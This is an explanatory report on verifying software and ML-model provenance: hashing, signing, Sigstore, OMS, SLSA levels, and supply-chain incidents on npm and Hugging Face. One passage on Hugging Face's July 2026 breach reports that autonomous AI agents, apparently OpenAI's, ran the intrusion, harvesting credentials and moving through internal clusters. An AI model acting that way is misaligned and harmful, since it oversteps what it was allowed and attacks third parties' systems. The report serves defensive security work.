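# Provenance and trust verification for vendor code, open-source dependencies and machine learning models

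## Three kinds of third-party artefact and the questions a buyer asks of them

Provenance and trust verification is the work of finding out where a piece of software came from, how it was made and whether it is safe to run. Almost every organisation has some use for it, because almost every organisation runs software that somebody else wrote. For decades that software was either commercial programs from a vendor or open-source code, which its authors publish for anyone to read, use and change. Companies and research groups now also publish trained machine learning models, many of them as files that anyone can download and run.

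Engineers call vendor code, open-source dependencies and machine learning models artefacts. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), applies the word to any set of bits that can serve as input or output for software, including datasets, code libraries, phone apps and AI models. A buyer needs only a narrower sense, in which an artefact is a file or set of files that one party makes and another runs. The supplier provides the artefact, and the verifier checks a claim about it. The verifier is usually the buyer, but sometimes an auditor or a hosting service that checks on behalf of many buyers.

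An imaginary hospital installs three artefacts: a commercial program that schedules operating theatres, an open-source Python library that extracts text from PDF files, and a language model that drafts summaries of referral letters. The model is open-weight, meaning its maker has published the trained model for download. The hospital wants an open-weight model so that it can run it on its own computers and patients' letters never leave the building.

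### The scheduling program

The vendor's programmers write source code, the human-readable text of the program, and keep it private. A build pipeline, a series of automated steps on the vendor's servers, collects the source and the outside libraries it relies on, compiles everything into machine instructions, runs tests and packs the result into an installer. The vendor puts the installer on its download site. The hospital gets only the compiled program. Its staff can run it, but to read its logic they would have to work backwards from the machine instructions, which is slow and which many licences forbid.

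The vendor prints a string of 64 letters and digits beside the download link. This is a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a very common choice, returns 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single bit of the file flips about half the bits of the hash. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and brute force would take around 2^128 attempts, which is far beyond any computer. The hospital can therefore hash its own copy and compare the result with the printed string. This check is only as reliable as the source of the string, because an intruder who can replace the installer on the vendor's website can probably replace the string too.

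A digital signature protects against that intruder. The vendor generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a file f, the vendor computes the hash H(f) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature s. Anyone with the public key can then use it to check s against H(f). The check succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed that exact hash. An intruder who controls the website but not the private key can swap the file but cannot make a signature that passes the check.

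The hospital also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate authority, a company whose business includes checking identities, signs a short document called a certificate that links the public key to the vendor's name. The hospital's operating system comes with a list of authorities that its maker accepts, so it can display the vendor's name when somebody opens an installer.

### The PDF library

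The library's developers, who may be volunteers or a company's employees, write its source code in public on a site such as GitHub. For each release, they bundle the code into a package and upload it to a registry, a public service that hosts artefacts for download, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A programmer at the hospital types one command, and an installation tool fetches the package.

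The hospital receives far more with an open-source package than it got from the vendor. It can usually read the code inside the package, and it can also read the public source. The package should correspond to that source but may not, because the package is whatever file the uploader sent to the registry, and the source is kept on a different site.

The one-line command also installs the other libraries that the requested library relies on, and the libraries those rely on in turn. These are called transitive dependencies. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of Log4j, a Java package that records what a program does, which was found as many as twelve layers down in other software. The Log4Shell flaw in Log4j let an attacker run code on a remote machine by typing some trivial text into a web form. Repairs were slow, partly because in some programming languages several intermediate packages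 had to issue updates before the one at the end of the chain was safe.

Developers downloaded components 9.8 trillion times in 2025 from Maven Central (for Java), PyPI, npm and NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET), according to the security vendor Sonatype's 2026 report, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises in *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. Automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, so the figure reflects how heavily the registries are used, not how many packages they hold. Sonatype also found 454,648 new malicious packages that year. Most were more a nuisance than a danger: the company filed 56% of its recorded cases under "repository abuse", such as attempts to get people to click on spam links, and another 28% as unwanted items such as empty packages. If those shares hold for the 2025 finds, some 70,000 packages remain, including those that steal passwords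 or fetch further malware.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, considers current funding models for public package registries inadequate as infrastructure and security costs rise (Woollacott, 2026, *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*).

### The language model

The hospital chooses Qwen3.8-27B for its letters, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), it collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month on Hugging Face, the main registry for models, and gained popularity faster than any earlier model there.

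The "27B" stands for about 27 billion weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. They were produced by a training run rather than written by a programmer. During training, a program gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In its simplest form the adjustment is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the full list of weights, L(w) is the error on the current batch, ∇L(w) is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this a very large number of times, and training a large model can take weeks or months.

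Training a model also involves deciding which text to use and in what proportions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry group's guide, gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. The coalition wants developers to keep a cryptographic record of these proportions, because an unnoticed change to them could bias the model's answers.

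The training program periodically saves a copy of the model's current weights, called a checkpoint, so that developers can resume after a crash or branch off in a new direction. After the main run, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as people's ratings of its answers. Different teams typically handle each stage, and the weights sit in storage in between. The coalition singles out that storage as a weak point because a malicious insider could alter the weights there, and every later product would inherit the change.

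Chaudhuri and colleagues define a build as the transformation of input artefacts, plus some parameters, into output artefacts. A training run meets this definition because it turns datasets and settings into weights. A software vendor's pipeline normally follows a recipe stored in a file, but Chuvakin (2025) observes in *Same same but also different*, guidance from Google Cloud, that AI training often consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records.

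Alibaba then uploads the finished model to Hugging Face, where each model's page is a repository. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a repository as a version-controlled folder, so its history records every change to the files. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models for 2025, and 凤凰网 reported that the figure had passed 3 million by the end of November 2026, alongside a million datasets.

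The hospital does not download Alibaba's own upload because its 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 54 gigabytes, more than the hospital's graphics card can hold. Quantization means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. At four bits each, the same model shrinks to about 14 gigabytes and usually loses some quality. Larger models need quantization even more. CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) puts the files of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1.56 terabytes. A machine that reads a gigabyte a second would need 26 minutes to hash them.

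Somebody other than the original maker often does the quantizing. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a fast-growing layer of intermediary organisations that quantize, fine-tune and repackage base models. Developers have published more than 170,000 models derived from the Qwen family, according to 凤凰网. An earlier and smaller tally, in a dataset on the registry called *hf derivatives monthly*, lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, of which 94,320 are adapters (small sets of extra weights that a user applies on top of an existing model), 28,908 are fine-tuned versions, 9,564 are quantized versions and the rest are of other kinds. So the hospital's copy comes from an uploader who works for neither Alibaba nor Hugging Face. Its bytes differ from Alibaba's throughout, so its hash would not match the original's even if the uploader did everything honestly.

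A model arrives as a folder containing its weights, in a format such as safetensors or GGUF, and a configuration file that lists its layers and their sizes. To run it, the hospital also needs loader code, which reads the weights into memory and computes with them. Sometimes that code comes in the folder, but more often it is an open-source package from PyPI with its own transitive dependencies, so a model rarely comes without ordinary software. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore treat a model as a pairing of code and weights. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in 2023 and early 2024 did their damage through code that ran on the downloader's machine.

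Models usually arrive without their training data. Some makers do publish it, such as Ai2 (2026), a research institute that releases its training data, data mixtures and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. But models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

### Five questions

The hospital's security officer has to approve all three installations, and can ask the same things about each:

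1. Is the file unaltered?
2. Who released it?
3. How did its makers produce it?
4. What did they make it from?
5. What will it do?

Four terms go with these questions. An artefact has integrity if it is byte for byte what its supplier released, and authenticity if its named publisher is the party that released it. Provenance, which covers the third and fourth questions, is a record of how, where and from what inputs the artefact was made. SLSA, an industry specification, grades how well such a record resists tampering. Trustworthiness, which belongs to the last question, means that the artefact will do what its user needs and nothing harmful.

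People often confuse these properties, which is risky because an artefact can have one without the others. If the hospital installs a malicious package whose name is one letter away from a popular one, the hash will match because the file is intact, but the hospital will have the wrong package. In 2020 intruders got into the update process of the software company SolarWinds and planted a Trojan horse, harmful code inside a legitimate product. The update carried the company's valid signature, and customers received it exactly as the company had released it. Provenance does not guarantee good behaviour either. A model's training record may be accurate and show that half the data came from a source no hospital would accept.

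Software can cause harm even if no one has tampered with it. Chaudhuri and colleagues borrow a distinction from the Google engineer Russ Cox between an attack, in which someone alters software before delivery, and a vulnerability, which is an often unintentional flaw. Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j. The software came from its real authors and did what they had written it to do, but it still gave attackers a way into millions of applications and devices. Conversely, many unsigned packages from hobbyists are harmless.

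Practitioners' lists tend to stop before the fifth question. Chuvakin advises organisations to start by recording where an artefact came from, who authored, changed or trained it, which datasets went into it and which source code generated it. The Google white paper leaves the quality of a model's behaviour to a separate document. The reason is that the first four questions are about the past, and somebody knows the answers even if they don't disclose them, whereas the fifth is about inputs that nobody has tried yet.

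Every check the officer makes starts from a trust root, which is a party or device that the officer has to believe without being able to check it. For the scheduling program, the trust roots include the certificate authority that vouched for the vendor's name and the maker of the operating system, which put that authority on its list. For the library, they also include the operators of PyPI, who decide which account may upload under which name. The model has more trust roots, because the officer has to believe the uploader's claim to have started from Alibaba's file and whatever Alibaba has disclosed about its training data, and has to trust Hugging Face to deliver the same file that the uploader sent. In all three cases, the officer also has to trust the hospital's own computer, which calculates the hash and displays the result.

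## Signatures and names: is this the file its publisher released?

A valid digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the file. The hospital's security officer still has to connect that key to a publisher. Commercial vendors, open-source registries and model makers link keys to publishers in different ways.

### Code-signing certificates

The vendor of the scheduling program sends its public key and proof of its legal identity, such as a company registration, to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate with an expiry date. For each release, the vendor attaches the signature and the certificate to the installer. Usually it also asks a timestamping service to sign the installer's hash and the current time, so that customers' computers will still accept the installer after the certificate expires.

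When somebody at the hospital opens the installer, the operating system checks the signature, the authority that issued the certificate, and whether that authority has revoked the certificate. Then it displays the vendor's name.

All of this depends on the vendor keeping a private key secret for as long as the certificate lasts. A thief who copies the key can sign malware in the vendor's name until somebody notices and the authority revokes the certificate. The SolarWinds intruders did not need to steal a key, because the company's own release process signed the update after they had altered it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), another guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, nevertheless cites SolarWinds as an example of a leaked key.

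Certificates are less common in open source, where a volunteer may not want to pay for one or guard a key for years. Microsoft's NuGet registry has supported them since 2018, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), but npm in 2023 and PyPI in 2024 adopted a system called Sigstore instead.

### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Sigstore is an OpenSSF project that lets people sign files without keeping a private key. "Keyless" is a slight misnomer, because a key does exist for a few minutes. A developer who wants to sign the PDF library goes through these steps:

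1. The developer logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub, and the provider issues a signed token that contains the account's identity. An automated workflow can get a token too, in which case the token contains the name of the code repository and of the workflow file.
2. The signing program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
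3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the login identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the file's hash, throws away the private key and sends the signature and certificate to a transparency log.
5. The log returns a proof that it has recorded the entry, and the developer publishes this proof with the file.

A user can check the file years after the certificate expires, because the log records that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid.

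The log is a Merkle tree. Its operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator can prove that a log of a billion entries contains a certain signature by supplying about 30 hashes, which are enough to recompute the path from that entry up to the root. Anyone who has kept an old root can also ask for proof that the current log still contains everything the old one did.

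An insider who can use a company's login can still get a certificate and sign a model as the company. The log makes the signature public, but the company will find out only if somebody there monitors the log for its name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces a program for signing models, therefore overstates the protection when it presents the log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

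Sigstore also checks less than a certificate authority does when it vets a company. It verifies only that somebody could log in to an account, so the user has to know whose account it is. The trust roots are the login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and the operator of the log.

### Signing a model of many files

A model is a folder of files, and signing each one separately would be clumsy and unsafe. An attacker could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine but outdated configuration file from another, and every signature would pass. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that avoids this. The signing program hashes every file and lists the names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest once and saves the result as a small separate file, without changing the model's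 files. OMS works with keyless signing, ordinary certificates and plain key pairs.

CoSAI points out that separate hashes also save time, because a computer can calculate many of them in parallel. If a registry offers a model in several formats, a user who needs only one can check just that format's files. For extremely large files, the manifest can list hashes for parts of each file.

Suppose the hospital decides to take the original 54-gigabyte Qwen release after all, and suppose that Alibaba has signed it with OMS and Sigstore. The check would go as follows:

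1. The officer downloads the folder and the signature file, and starts the verification program. The program needs to know where both are, which identity should have signed (for example, the e-mail address of Alibaba's release team) and which login provider vouches for that identity.
2. The program checks that Sigstore's authority issued the certificate, that the identity and the provider in it match what the officer typed, and that the log recorded the signature in time.
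3. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the manifest.
4. It hashes each file on the hospital's disk and compares the result with the manifest.
5. It accepts the model only if every hash matches.

The program should also reject any file in the folder that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise an attacker could leave the weights untouched and add a malicious loading script beside them. CoSAI suggests that registries also refuse uploads containing unlisted files.

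A signature protects a model only between signing and checking. CoSAI therefore advises producers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before publication. It also advises users to check the signature again just before loading the model into memory. OpenSSF recommends checks when somebody uploads a model to a registry, selects it for an application or uses it as the starting point for another model.

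### What hashing costs

Hashing takes nearly all of the time, because the signature covers only a short list. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash algorithm, for GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model. At that rate, the 54-gigabyte Qwen release would take a little under three minutes and the 1.56-terabyte Kimi K3 about 78 minutes. These longer times are extrapolations, because GPT2-XL was the largest model they tested.

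Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that verification takes several minutes for 100 gigabytes and tens of minutes for models approaching a terabyte. They also estimate that 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours. That is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes, several times faster than their first estimate.

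These figures don't justify skipping the check after a download. Fetching 54 gigabytes at one gigabit per second takes more than seven minutes, and hashing adds less than half of that even at the slowest rate.

The hashing overhead is harder to accept for a company that starts copies of a model all day and wants to check each one. Checking each copy is useful because somebody can change a file after an earlier check and before the model runs. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models. Their system, Sentry, hashes the weights after they reach the graphics card that will run the model. It cuts them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree.

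The fastest version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times faster than the baseline on an ordinary processor. The gains were smallest with SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it. The comparison also favours the graphics card, because the baseline hashed each model as one sequential stream on a machine with 64 processor cores. Spreading blocks over those cores would have narrowed the gap. A publisher has to use the same method, because the root of a Merkle tree differs from the file's plain SHA-256 hash.

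### How many releases carry a signature

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) checked the latest release of each package on four large open-source registries: npm, PyPI, RubyGems (for Ruby) and Crates.io (for Rust). Between 2.0% and 6.6% of these releases, depending on the registry, had a provenance attestation, which is a signed record of how a release was built. The study counted all packages equally, regardless of how many users they had, so the share of downloads with an attestation could be quite different.

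Because so few packages have attestations, few users will find it odd when one is missing. An attacker who steals a developer's upload password can therefore publish a release without one, even if the package's earlier releases had them. If the officer required attestations, they would have to refuse at least 93% of packages. A more practical rule is to record which packages have had attestations and treat a new release without one as a warning.

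NVIDIA has gone further than other model publishers in signing its own models. Every NVIDIA model published in NGC, the company's catalogue, has had an OMS signature since March 2025, according to the NVIDIA section of CoSAI's guide. This does not show how many customers check the signatures.

Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that signatures still matter even though most people now download from a few well-run registries that can protect their own files, because that protection ends when a file leaves the registry. Companies copy packages to internal mirrors, host them again elsewhere and carry them by hand onto networks with no internet connection, as a hospital might do with a model that reads patients' letters. A signature can travel with the files, so the officer can check them on the isolated network. It only helps if the files are still the ones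 the publisher signed, so Alibaba's signature would not cover a quantized copy that somebody else had made.

### Valid signatures and wrong names

A valid signature shows that a user has the right file only if the identity behind the signature belongs to the publisher the user has in mind. Cryptography does not establish this. Users mostly infer it from names, which can change hands or look alike.

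A flaw in npm that researchers disclosed in October 2026 shows how a name can pass to a new owner. npm's Trusted Publishing feature, generally available since July 2025, works much like keyless signing. In the package's npm settings, the developer enters the repository on GitHub and the workflow file that have permission to release new versions. Each run of the workflow then gets a signed token from GitHub. npm swaps this token for publishing rights that expire after a few minutes, so there is no password to steal.

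npm recorded the repository by name, in the form owner/repository. When a developer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become free, and anybody could register it, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish new versions of the package. The security company Bloom Security tried this on a package of its own, and it worked. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month between them. A malicious release could have included a script that npm runs automatically on every machine that installs the update.

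npm could have prevented this by checking the permanent numbers that GitHub gives every repository and owner. These numbers stay the same when a name changes, and GitHub includes both in the token. GitHub, which owns npm, has since changed the system so that the first successful release ties a package's settings to the permanent numbers, and unused settings expire after 48 hours. It did not say whether the change also covers packages published before it. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. Bloom found the same weakness in npm's connection to GitLab.

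A release by this route would have carried a valid provenance attestation, because the attacker's repository built it. Help Net Security advises users to check that the attestation names the repository they expect. This works if the user knows the project's new address, but not if they know only the old one, which the attacker's repository now uses. Comparing the permanent numbers would reveal the switch. Many packages also give users no address to compare. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* found no valid link to a source repository for 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry.

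Attackers can also get valid provenance without an abandoned name. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how intruders took over a Red Hat maintainer's account in June 2026 and published malicious npm packages from the company's real repository.

A Hugging Face model's name consists of an account name and a repository name, and many programs fetch a model by that name whenever they start. If an account's owner deletes it and the registry lets somebody else register the name, those programs will fetch the new owner's files without any error. The same can happen after a rename if the old name becomes available. Users can protect themselves by having their programs request a fixed version of the model by its hash, because a new owner can't supply different files under the same hash.

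A name can also mislead users when it has never changed owners. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which posed as OpenAI's release of its Privacy Filter model. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to download the folder and run one of two files in it.

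The main file, a Python script, began by printing fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested it verified checksums. The function switched off the security checks on its internet connection, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows machines, further steps installed a program that collected browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. Because the command was on another site, the attackers could change it at any time without altering any file in the repository or its hash, so even a perfect integrity check on the folder would not have detected the change.

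The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. It also found six more repositories with nearly the same script under another account. Five of them had GGUF in their names, a common format for quantized models and the kind of file the hospital was looking for when it went to fetch a smaller version of Qwen.

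CoSAI argues that signing would prevent such impersonation, because nobody could pass off a model as a company's work if the company signed all its models. This is true for a user who knows that OpenAI signs its models and has the verification program check for OpenAI's identity. But the attackers could have signed the folder with a new Google account, and the check would have succeeded for anyone who copied the expected identity from the repository's page. The officer needs to get the identity from somewhere else, such as the company's website, a contract or an earlier release.

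### Showing that a registry's files did not change

Users of a registry depend on it to deliver the file that the uploader sent. In July 2026 an intruder broke into the internal systems of one registry, Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data processing and ran code on one of its machines. The attacker then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company, which analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions, believed that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

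Hugging Face said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. It made a stronger claim about its container images (packaged copies of software ready to run) and published packages, which it said had been "verified clean". It did not say how it had reached either conclusion, and at the time it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

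A finding of no evidence of tampering is only as reliable as the records that investigators searched. An intruder with enough access may be able to alter files and then the logs. To rule out tampering, the company would have to compare its files with a reference that the intruder could not have reached.

If a publisher signs a model before uploading it, anyone can still verify the file after an intruder breaks into the registry, because the intruder cannot forge the signature without also taking over the publisher's login or key. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised registry altering a model, but this is true only for signed models whose users know to expect a signature. An intruder could still delete the signature or restore an old, genuine version with a known flaw.

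Unsigned models have to be checked against some other record. Hugging Face's repositories use Git, a version-control system in which each version's identifier is a hash that depends on its files and on the previous version. For large files such as weights, the history contains the file's SHA-256 hash instead of the file. If an intruder replaced the stored weights without changing the history, hashing the weights again would reveal the mismatch. An intruder who could also rewrite the history could make the hashes match, but anyone outside the company who had recorded the old identifier would find that it no longer existed.

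A registry could do this systematically by putting the identifiers of all its repositories into a Merkle tree every day and sending the root hash to several outside organisations. After an intrusion, it would hash its files again, rebuild the tree and compare the root with the outsiders' copies. Hashing each petabyte at one gigabyte per second would take a single machine nearly twelve days, but many machines could share the work.

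Even a matching root would not rule out a malicious upload through a user's account. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and to review recent account activity. Someone with a stolen token could upload altered weights as a new version, and the registry would add it to the history and the next day's tree as usual. A user might notice only if the publisher had signed earlier versions and the new one was unsigned or signed under a different identity.

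## Build provenance: how was this made, and what does the record prove?

A publisher can unknowingly sign a malicious file, as SolarWinds did in 2020. Intruders got into the servers that built Orion, the company's network monitoring software used by businesses and governments, and installed a small hidden program. When a build began, the program replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original after the compiler had read the copy. The malicious code was never in the company's source repository, so reviewing the repository would not have revealed it. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed the signed update.

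Those customers had a valid signature but no way to tell that the build had been tampered with. Build provenance documents that step in a signed record of which machine built the file, from which source code and by which instructions. SLSA's specification, now at version 1.2, lists SolarWinds among the attacks it could have helped against. Most of the help would have come from its rules for protecting build servers, because a record from an infiltrated server could have named the right source code and the right server and still accompanied a malicious update.

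### What the record contains

The usual format for build provenance is in-toto, an open standard for signed statements about software. An in-toto attestation is an envelope that holds a statement and its signature. The statement has a subject, which identifies the file by name and hash, a predicate, which holds the claims about that file, and a predicate type, which the verifying program uses to determine what kind of claims to expect. The same envelope format can also carry a test report or a list of components.

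For builds, the predicate normally follows SLSA's provenance format. The table shows the main fields in the record for version 1.161.9 of @tanstack/history, a JavaScript package for web pages from the open-source project TanStack. The record was accurate, although attackers published this version on 11 May 2026 and it contained malware.

| Field | Content for this release |
|---|---|
| Subject | The package's name and version, with the SHA-512 hash of the package file |
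| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| Build type | A workflow on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs |
| External parameters | Repository TanStack/router, workflow file release.yml, branch main |
| Resolved dependencies | The same repository, with the hash of one commit (a saved version of the source) |
| Builder | A GitHub-hosted runner, which is a temporary machine that carries out the job |
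| Invocation | The web address of the workflow run |

External parameters are the values that someone outside the build platform can set, so an attacker might try to change them. The commit hash identifies the exact version of every file in the repository, including the workflow file with the build instructions.

The "resolved dependencies" in a provenance record seldom include everything that went into the build. Under SLSA, platforms need only make a best effort at completeness, even at Build Level 3, currently the highest level. GitHub's records for npm packages normally list the project's own repository but not the other packages that the build downloads, which may number in the hundreds.

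### Levels for builds and for source code

The record contains no grade. SLSA grades the platform that produced it, on a scale that its specification calls the build track:

- Level 1: a provenance record exists. Nobody has to sign it, so it helps mainly against mistakes.
- Level 2: a hosted platform, not a developer's own computer, runs the build and signs the record.
- Level 3: the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps that developers write.

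Version 1.2 added a source track, which grades how code gets into the repository. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 also requires the project to preserve the history of its branches and record how each change came in. At Level 3 the hosting platform must continuously enforce the project's technical rules, such as passing tests before a merge. At Level 4 a second trusted person must review every change.

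A package's SLSA level does not extend to its dependencies. The hospital's PDF library could come from a Level 3 platform and still install a dozen other libraries with no provenance. SLSA recommends checking each dependency separately.

### Checking a record

Suppose a programmer at the hospital wanted @tanstack/history for an internal web page. A full check of the record would go like this:

1. Verify the signature on the envelope, which for npm packages comes from Sigstore, and the proof that the transparency log recorded it.
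2. Hash the downloaded package and compare the result with the subject.
3. Look up the builder in the hospital's own list of trusted platforms, which gives the highest level that the hospital accepts for each one.
4. Compare the repository, workflow file and branch with the expected ones, and reject the package if the record contains any unexpected parameter.
5. Optionally, do the same for the package's dependencies.

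Many users stop after the second step because npm's built-in command for checking signatures goes no further. The fourth step takes more effort, because somebody has to write down in advance what to expect, but it is the step that catches an impostor who builds a package in their own repository. Version 1.161.9 would still have passed the first four steps if the hospital accepted GitHub's runners at Level 2.

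### From a valid record to a safe file

People who treat provenance as a safety check rely on a longer argument than they usually spell out:

1. The signature on the record is genuine.
2. What the record contains is true.
3. The record lists everything that affected the build.
4. The project's developers meant to release the source code that the record names.
5. What they meant to release is harmless.
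6. Therefore the file is safe.

Cryptography establishes only that the signature is genuine. Whether the contents are true depends on the build platform, and the remaining premises depend on people and systems that the platform may not observe. SLSA's specification gives SpySheriff, malicious software sold as protection against spyware, as an example of a product whose makers had bad intentions. Accurate provenance would have shown that it came from those makers. In the 2026 attacks on TanStack, keyv and GHAPPIER's host package, earlier premises failed, although the signatures were genuine and the records accurate.

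### TanStack: an input that the record left out

traeai's *Postmortem* reprints the account that Tanner Linsley of TanStack published on the day of the attack. The attacker opened a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code, from a separate copy of the repository. One of TanStack's workflows ran automatically on such proposals to measure their effect on the size of the finished library. In doing so it executed the attacker's code. That code wrote malicious files to a cache, a store of downloaded packages that GitHub keeps so that later builds run faster. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it.

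Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the project's real source code along with the poisoned cache. The malicious code then stole the login token that GitHub had issued to the workflow for publishing to npm. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, it used the token to upload 84 malicious versions of 42 packages directly to npm.

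The records correctly named the repository, the workflow file, the branch and GitHub's runner, but they didn't list the cache through which the malware got in. The premise that the record lists everything that affected the build was therefore false. Anyone who checked the named commit would have found clean source code, as a reviewer at SolarWinds would have.

The records also left out how the run had ended. The malware had broken TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step and failed. SLSA (2026), the SLSA project's reply to the attack, points out that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have caught the malicious releases within minutes, and that standard verification tools don't check a run's status.

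This check would have worked only as an alarm after publication. By Linsley's timeline, npm received the first batch eight seconds before the run ended, before any failure was visible. The check also relied on the attacker carelessly breaking the tests. Linsley counts that as luck, because an attacker who kept them working could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack had no alarm of its own, and an outside researcher reported the malware about half an hour after the first upload.

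### Was it Level 3?

Several reports said the malicious packages carried SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. SANS Internet Storm Center, a service that tracks security threats, cited the companies Wiz, StepSecurity and Snyk and called this the first documented npm attack of its kind. If the Level 3 label were right, SLSA's highest build level would have failed.

The SLSA project disputes the label and puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. The specification's isolation rules for Level 3 are concrete enough to check against Linsley's account:

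- No build may insert false entries into a cache that another build uses. The workflow that measured pull requests did this to the release workflow.
- No build may reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. The malware took the workflow's login token, which was enough to get a signing certificate from Sigstore in the workflow's name.
- No build may influence the environment of a later build. The poisoned cache did so hours after the pull request had closed.

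The Level 3 label was therefore wrong. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the rules are public and the facts come from the victim. The records contain no level, so somebody has to judge the platform, and several security companies apparently judged it too generously.

The project also claims that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack. This is true of the route through the cache, but the project concedes that an attacker who fully controls code inside a trusted builder can still produce a record that passes verification. SLSA also does not examine whether a workflow runs strangers' code, and the attacker got in through a workflow that did.

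To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers have to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so that their build steps cannot access the signing identity. Users then no longer have to trust every developer's workflow, but they do have to trust whoever controls the shared one.

### keyv and GHAPPIER: the wrong person's code

On 4 August 2026 attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a JavaScript storage library with about 127 million downloads a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* reports that they pushed malicious files directly to the main branch and immediately made a release. GitHub Actions built the release and signed its provenance. Every field in the provenance was correct, and the commit it listed contained the malware.

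The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole the credentials it found on each machine and used them to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages. Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* names keyv and eight related packages as the starting point. Counts of the total affected packages differ widely. Infosecurity Magazine gives more than 430, and SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* gives more than 1,280.

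The GHAPPIER attack of 9 September was smaller but has a more detailed timeline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. An intruder used the account of the maintainer of the package @dforge-core/dforge-mcp for 105 minutes. The intruder changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without a person present. The malicious release was the latest version for almost 36 minutes. It contained GHAPPIER, a loader that fetches further malware, as one line in a 99-kilobyte file.

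Sigstore's log still holds the attestation for that release, including the hash of the intruder's commit. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm and no forged record. The intruder did only what the account's owner was allowed to do. A record can identify the commit and the account behind it, but not whether the owner was the person using the account. A genuine attestation therefore does not prove that the developers meant to release the code, and in this case they had not.

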